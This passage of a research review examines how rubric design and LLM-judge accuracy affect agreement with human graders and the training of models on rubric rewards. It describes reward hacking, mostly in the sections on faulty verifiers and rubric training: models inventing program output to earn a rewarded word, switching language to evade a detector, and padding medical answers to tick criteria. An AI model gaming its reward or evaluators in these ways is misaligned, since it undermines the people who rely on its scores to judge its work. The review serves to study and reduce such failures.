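Some changes to rubrics bring LLM judges' scores closer to people's. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score school essays that people had already graded. In the basic version, a model scored every criterion at once. In the edited version, it scored each criterion separately, with extra context and three essays that people had scored high, medium and low.

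The edited version improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores on all 13 criteria, though some gains were tiny. On word choice for one essay question, Kendall's tau rose from 0.439 to 0.554. Llama's results were less consistent, and its agreement on word choice was lower with the edited version (0.507) than with the basic one (0.527).

Asking about each criterion separately had a much larger effect in a second task, where the models checked whether a response had followed a list of instructions. Tau rose from 0.167 to 0.464 for GPT-4o and from 0.166 to 0.445 for Llama. When the models answered all the questions together, they leaned heavily towards "yes". This tendency resembles the halo effect in human graders, and separating the questions reduces it without narrowing the rubric. Adding examples made little further difference on this task.

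The edited essay rubric also made GPT-4o more consistent with itself. On the same essay question, the agreement between its overall scores and its scores on separate criteria rose from 0.750 to 0.839. Its self-consistency and its agreement with people rose together here, unlike in Han and Kim's experiment.

A likely reason is that Huynh and colleagues' examples contained information about how people grade. Han and Kim's editor also attached examples to some clauses, but it chose work on which the five judges had been unanimous, so the examples could only convey the judges' own standard. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the age of the models, and no experiment has isolated the effect of this difference.

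### Dropping the criteria that judges dispute

Another option is to delete disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, a different team, give each criterion a score based on how often all the judges agree about it:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1 + \text{answers on which all judges agree}}{2 + \text{answers graded}}$$

With the strictest cut-off of 0.80, a criterion is kept if the judges agree on nine answers out of ten, which gives 10/12, or 0.83, and dropped if they agree on only eight. The filter uses no human scores. On a set of legal tasks, it raised agreement between the judges' majority verdicts and human verdicts from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

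This is useful evidence that disagreement among models can help identify verdicts that people would reject. A developer without human scores could use the filter to decide which criteria to trust.

But the filter changed no verdicts. The researchers reused the same judgments and counted fewer of them, so kappa rose only because they left criteria out. The committee that considered dropping originality because its graders disagreed about it faced the same choice. A higher kappa on the remaining criteria doesn't show whether the shorter rubric measures legal work better. To find that out, we would need to compare total scores before and after filtering with lawyers' overall judgments of the same documents.

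Another concern is that the filter can remove many criteria. On one set of financial tasks, it kept only 286 of 624. On the legal tasks, a criterion's score correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well the judges matched people on it. The judges were also more lenient, passing 56% to 63% of cases, compared with 47% for people. If all the judges are too lenient on a criterion, they will agree about it, and the filter will keep it.

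### Grading against an official answer

The most favourable results for LLM judges come from examinations with official answers. Lin (2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Two models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and graded one another's answers. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges gave nearly the same scores as cheaper ones.

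Judges can agree and still all be wrong, so Lin added two sets of answers with known scores. Blank answers got zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. These checks rule out a judge that passes everything, though they are much easier tests than the small edits that Chen and colleagues used.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. The table gives the intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient that also counts differences in severity between judges as error.

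| What the judges had | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 |
| Official answer without criteria or levels | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the detailed criteria made no measurable difference, but also removing the official answer lowered reliability and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The mathematics question was an exception, presumably because the judges could work out the answer themselves. Agreement seems to have come mainly from a shared source of correct information, and the detailed criteria added little.

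Lin also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.983 for questions with only two possible scores, but cautions that two-level rubrics largely guarantee agreement. Two judges who think an answer is worth 80% and 95% may both have to give it full marks. The remaining disagreements are easy to overlook because right and wrong answers are so far apart on this scale.

A low coefficient can mislead in the same way. On six questions whose sources published no scoring criteria, the intraclass correlation was only 0.466, even though the judges' scores for the same answer were about as close together as on the questions with detailed rubrics. The coefficient was low because all the answers got similar marks.

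In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built each answer to contain or omit specific items, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 across the checklist items was 0.52 for both the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, so the judge's low KR-20 does not show that it was unreliable.

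Zhu also simulated a judge with the same error rate on different sets of answers, and KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality. The real judge's errors tended to occur together, which raised its KR-20 above the value of about 0.47 that independent errors at the same rates would have given. Comparing verdicts with the correct ones was more informative, since it showed that Haiku accepted 10.4% of items missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present.

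Few essays come with correct verdicts like these. In Lin's study, the judges gave the six writers' essays marks that differed by at most 4% of the maximum, with or without a detailed rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell good prose from better prose. Lin had no human markers for comparison, so the judges' close agreement fits either explanation.

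## Whether consistent rubric grading gives a better training target

A model trained on rewards from an LLM judge that favours long answers learns to write longer answers. A bias that would distort only a few scores in an examination can therefore affect everything the model writes.

### How a rubric reward trains a model

Rubric rewards are a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. For each question, the model writes several different answers. An LLM judge, acting as the verifier, checks each answer against a rubric for that question and gives a verdict $g_k$ of 1 or 0 on each criterion. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

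$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Some rubrics also list faults, and an answer then earns the weight of each fault it avoids. The usual training method next compares each answer with the others for the same question by calculating its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{sd}(R)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

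Suppose a parent writes that her baby has a fever. The rubric gives a weight of 5 to saying when to seek urgent care, 3 to explaining how to take a temperature and 2 to recommending fluids. The model writes four answers. One meets every criterion, one covers only urgent care, one covers only temperature and fluids, and one meets none. Their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes answers like the first more likely and answers like the last less likely. It doesn't reinforce or discourage the middle two, which get the same reward even though one of them omits the most important advice.

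### Why optimization changes the question

A score for organisation alone becomes a worse guide to quality if students respond by neglecting originality, and training can make a model neglect it much more than students do.

Suppose a model divides limited effort between two traits, in amounts $a$ and $b$ that satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and that quality is $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. If the reward is $a + b$, the model does best by dividing its effort equally, and quality reaches its maximum of 1. If the reward is $a$ alone, the model does best with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and quality is about 0.71. That result would be the same even if every judge agreed perfectly about $a$.

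Training can even make the model worse. Suppose it starts with $a = b = 0.6$, which leaves some of the available effort unused and gives a quality of 0.85. Training on the first trait alone raises the reward from 0.6 to 1 while quality falls to 0.71. This is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. Giving the second trait a little weight, with a reward of $0.9a + 0.1b$, helps only slightly, and quality ends at 0.78.

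The example assumes that training continues until the reward reaches its maximum. In practice, a developer may stop earlier, and a model may improve on both traits at once. But the example shows why random error is less of a threat here. Adding random noise to a reward of $a + b$ makes the best division of effort harder to find but doesn't change it.

### Random error mostly slows learning

We can work out how much random error weakens the signal. Let $r^*$ be 1 if an answer really meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier passes good answers at the true-positive rate (TPR) and bad ones at the false-positive rate (FPR). If its mistakes depend on nothing else, the expected verdict is

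$$E[g \mid r^*] = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,r^*$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when the training method subtracts the group's average. What remains is the real difference between answers, multiplied by TPR − FPR. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use this result to organise a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers. A verifier that passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones gives a signal 70% as strong as a perfect verifier's. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it learns to prefer bad answers. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the signal further, but not its direction.)

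Models can tolerate a lot of this error. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which cuts the signal to a fifth. A Qwen model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Slower learning is also a problem if the developer can't train for longer. In experiments with a fixed amount of training, random reversals lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

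Agreement statistics can be a poor guide to which verifier to train on. A model can usually learn from a verifier that makes random mistakes, even though such a verifier often gives different verdicts on the same answer. If a verifier instead passes every answer containing a particular word, its verdicts will be perfectly consistent, but the model may learn to include that word.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

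Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting errors in a verifier that was otherwise always right. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models answered about 20% correctly at the start and about 90% after training with the accurate verifier. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure the models' true accuracy during training on faulty rewards.

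| Planted error | What happened to real accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random mistakes | Delay |
| Rejecting right answers in a common format | Delay |
| Accepting wrong answers near the right one | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer that contains "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepting any answer that contains "python" | Collapse |

When the verifier rejected right answers, models learned to get around its errors. In an extreme version, it rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, though more slowly.

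Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage, and how much depended on what else the model did when it used the rewarded word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with the accurate verifier, 64.3% when the verifier rewarded "Certainly" and 0.6% when it rewarded "python". A model could begin with "Certainly" and still do the sum properly. But to use "python", the models wrote what looked like a computer program and, because they couldn't run it, made up its output. The verifier gave these answers full marks, so the models stopped working through the sums.

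Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages that the accurate verifier would have given to all answers containing a given phrase. Common phrases with a negative average tended to cause collapse, while common phrases with a positive average caused a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative average usually disappeared, because the models seldom used them and so seldom received the undeserved reward.

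The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. One verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, in either direction. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors, but it led to worse results, particularly for OLMo. Its errors probably taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low, whereas the first verifier's errors had no overall direction.

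Using the accurate verifier for one training step in ten largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the rewarded phrase and also learned to do the sums correctly.

These were simple sums with planted errors, and the verifier of a medical rubric probably has many smaller faults that interact. But similar failures occur without planted errors. In another study in the survey, an LLM judge tended to pass answers that opened like reasoning, and 94% of the outputs from the model trained with it ended up containing only the words "Thought Process:".

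### A more accurate verifier

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers compare the verifier with stronger models. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

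Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. In most of its errors, the weak verifier passed a criterion that the panel rejected.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to pass and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent progress by the end was false. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

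Scores on HealthBench showed the same difference. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, while with the strong verifier it finished at 0.316.

This is good evidence for using a more accurate verifier, but it doesn't show whether consistency helps, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare equally accurate verifiers that differed in how often they repeated their verdicts. The gap between the verifiers also looked smaller when measured by agreement with medical experts. The strong verifier scored 80.2 out of 100 and the weak one 76.3. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, so the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did.

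The two verifiers also made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted passages that were on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak verifier made these mistakes about seven times as often, but combining the two might do little to remove them because they share the same kinds of error.

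### The same judges with and without the rubric

Even a perfect verifier can only check what is in the rubric. To test the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Both methods gave a clear winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they did not, while the opposite happened on only eight.

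Without the rubrics, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics' weights suggest why. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should include, such as a particular fact or a warning to see a doctor, and only 8.6% was for avoiding faults such as false statements. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it might mislead. As we would expect from these weights, the share of inclusion criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6% to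 42.5% during training, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also almost tripled in length.

Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. When the model met more inclusion criteria on a given question, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the proportion of claims that were false did not. These are correlations, and nobody tested the explanation directly by retraining the model with more weight on avoiding faults.

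The judges who preferred the untrained model were also language models, and they may share biases. They had instructions to consider five dimensions, including conciseness and relevance, and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Their preference for shorter answers therefore partly reflects the instructions, and different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of verifier and subject.

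The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench questions. Among prompts with a clear winner under both methods, judges with the HealthBench rubrics preferred the trained model on 68%, and judges without them preferred the untrained model on 57%. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding faults, which may explain part of the difference. But the trained model was the same one as before, so the result doesn't show that training on HealthBench's rubrics would have produced a better model.

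### Where rubric training helped

The results depend heavily on the kind of question. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained separately on medicine, science, dialogue and writing. Two LLM judges compared each trained model's answers with those of the untrained Qwen3-4B, without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote each answer. The table gives the trained model's share of the clear decisions, averaged over three training runs.

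| Questions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% |
| Science | 99% | 10% |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% |
| Writing | 100% | 99% |

Rubric training doesn't always make answers worse. Both judges nearly always preferred the trained model in writing and leaned towards it in dialogue. The writing result needs some caution because models can also learn to please judges they weren't trained with. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model trained with one judge also fooled a stronger one, and won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test.

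The judges seem to disagree about the science answers because they weigh completeness and concision differently. The trained model's answers were more complete but full of unnecessary material. When DeepSeek assessed repetition and padding separately, it passed at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek evidently gave the extra content more weight than the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. As with the teachers who weighed language differently, more consistent judging would not settle which weighting is right.

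In medicine, the study also used criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer clearly stated an emergency referral. The share of HealthBench's ordinary criteria that the model met, weighted by importance, rose from 26.6% to 32.1%, but its score on the physicians' criteria, called appropriateness in the study, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

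DeepSeek, not physicians, applied those criteria, and the size of the fall depends on the judge. With a judge related to the training verifier, the loss was 8 points instead of 28. Appropriateness still fell under that judge, and also under GPT-5.6-luna.

### Changing how criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum. Under a sum, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras, as in the example of the feverish baby. Before training, the researchers checked for this incentive by editing the model's medical answers. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

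They then trained models on several versions of the reward. In one, they sorted the original criteria into two to five groups, and a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it. Their own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Ordinary criteria met |
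|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the criteria were combined helped, but shortening answers by 42% barely helped. The overall score did as well as the much more elaborate ProRubric. This fits Sadler's view that adding up separate criteria itself introduces error. In science, however, the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria also seems to matter there.

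No version of the medical reward in the table restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Adding a criterion that the answer should stay on topic and suit the person asking raised ProRubric's score to 43.1. But this criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so the improvement is not very surprising.

Grouping requirements into one criterion may also make verification harder. About a third of the verifier errors that Mahmoud and colleagues classified came from criteria with several requirements, where the verifier passed an answer that met only some of them. Splitting such a criterion makes each part easier to check, but in a weighted sum, meeting one part can then make up for failing another. A developer could avoid both problems by having the verifier check each part separately and giving credit only if all of them pass.

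ProRubric is one of the few remedies whose results researchers have checked without a rubric. On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions with fixed answers, the untrained model scored 65.2%, the model trained on a weighted sum 62.6% and the ProRubric model 65.1%. ProRubric avoided the weighted-sum model's loss but didn't improve medical knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the higher-scoring of the two trained models varied from run to run. The judges also disagreed about the medical answers, with DeepSeek preferring ProRubric's and GPT-5.6-luna the untrained model's.

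Rubrics can also be used to select good answers for a model to copy. The study fine-tuned a model on published answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts under the rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's. Training only on existing answers doesn't involve searching for new ways to raise the score, which may be why the model avoided the collapse. However, it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, and a larger model trained the same way lost 12 on GPQA Diamond.

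### Discarding answers on which judges disagree

If two judges give an answer very different ratings, a developer could leave that answer out of training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried this with pairs of LLM judges that each read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. When the ratings differed by more than a set amount, they replaced the answer's reward with its group's average, which made the answer's advantage zero, so the model learned nothing from it.

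Averaging two judges' scores did not improve on using the better judge alone. On HealthBench, a model trained with Gemini as the only judge scored 0.296, one trained with DeepSeek scored 0.338, and one trained on their average scored 0.307. Discarding the 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the last score to 0.347. The best result was 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best model trained with a single judge. It came from a different pair of judges and a method that also gave more weight to whichever judge was more confident.

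These gains depended on the cut-off. In a trial on 1,000 HealthBench questions, the score was 0.314 with no answers discarded, 0.273 with 2% discarded, 0.330 with 5% and 0.251 with 14%. There is no obvious reason why discarding 2% would lower the score and discarding 5% would raise it, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs. The published HealthBench intervals reflect which questions were in the test, not variation between runs.

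HealthBench is another rubric, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that a model's HealthBench score could rise while judges without a rubric came to prefer its untrained version. The only test without a rubric was GPQA Diamond, where the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant with five training runs each.

Discarding disputed answers wrongly assumes that disagreement is always an error. Liu and colleagues warn that the method could remove cases in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the other misses. It also keeps every answer that both judges overrate for the same reason, which are the most likely to teach the model the judges' shared bias. A developer could instead send disputed answers to a better judge, at least when the dispute concerns safety.

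### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, reason that a model can more easily exploit a criterion that is rewarded at every step. For instance, opening every answer with a neat summary might always satisfy "well-organized". They therefore ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step. They graded all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria so that the rewards stayed comparable.

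The training verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a stronger judge not used in training. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores rose and then fell, while the training verifier's scores kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's peak scores and late-training averages for the largest model.

| Test | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Peak, 50% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
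|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the late decline but did not prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given better results than continuing to train with dropout, especially in science. It is hard to know when to stop, however, because the training verifier's scores don't show when the peak has passed, and the stronger judge costs about 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the model's own probabilities. They measured how much less likely the model was to write rubric-guided answers when it could not see the rubric, and this gap was smallest at about the time the panel's scores peaked. But the gap tracks scores based on the rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

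Random dropping has the same limitation. Over many steps, every criterion loses about the same share of its influence, so the model still trains on the original rubric, only with more noise. If nothing in the rubric penalizes padding or false claims, dropping criteria will not add a penalty. Yang and colleagues tested their models on questions and rubrics they hadn't used in training, a harder test than reusing the training rubrics, but their main results include no comparison without a rubric.

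### Testing beyond the rubric

| Remedy | Tested with another rubric | Tested without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate verifier | HealthBench score rose | LLM judges still preferred the untrained medical model |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | Appropriateness partly recovered | MedQA score back to the untrained level |
| Discarding disputed answers | HealthBench score rose | No significant gain on GPQA Diamond |
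| Random dropping of criteria | Smaller late decline | Not in the main results |

Filling in missing details in the questions might also improve the reward. Physicians disagreed about HealthBench answers most often when the prompt left out information, and a verifier grading those answers lacks the same information about what the patient needs. The training experiments used existing sets of questions, so they can't show whether this would help. Giving rubric writers a reference answer may help too. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained on rubrics written with a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without one, but this test also relies on another rubric.

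Examinations with fixed answers avoid that problem, but they measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether an answer would help a worried parent. In all four studies of rubric training, language models decided which open-ended answers were better. The trained models were also small, mostly 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and all from the Qwen family. Physicians could compare answers from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which, much as the judges in Western Australia compared pairs of stories. If the physicians also preferred the untrained model's answers, developers would have much stronger grounds for changing the rubric before paying for a more consistent verifier.
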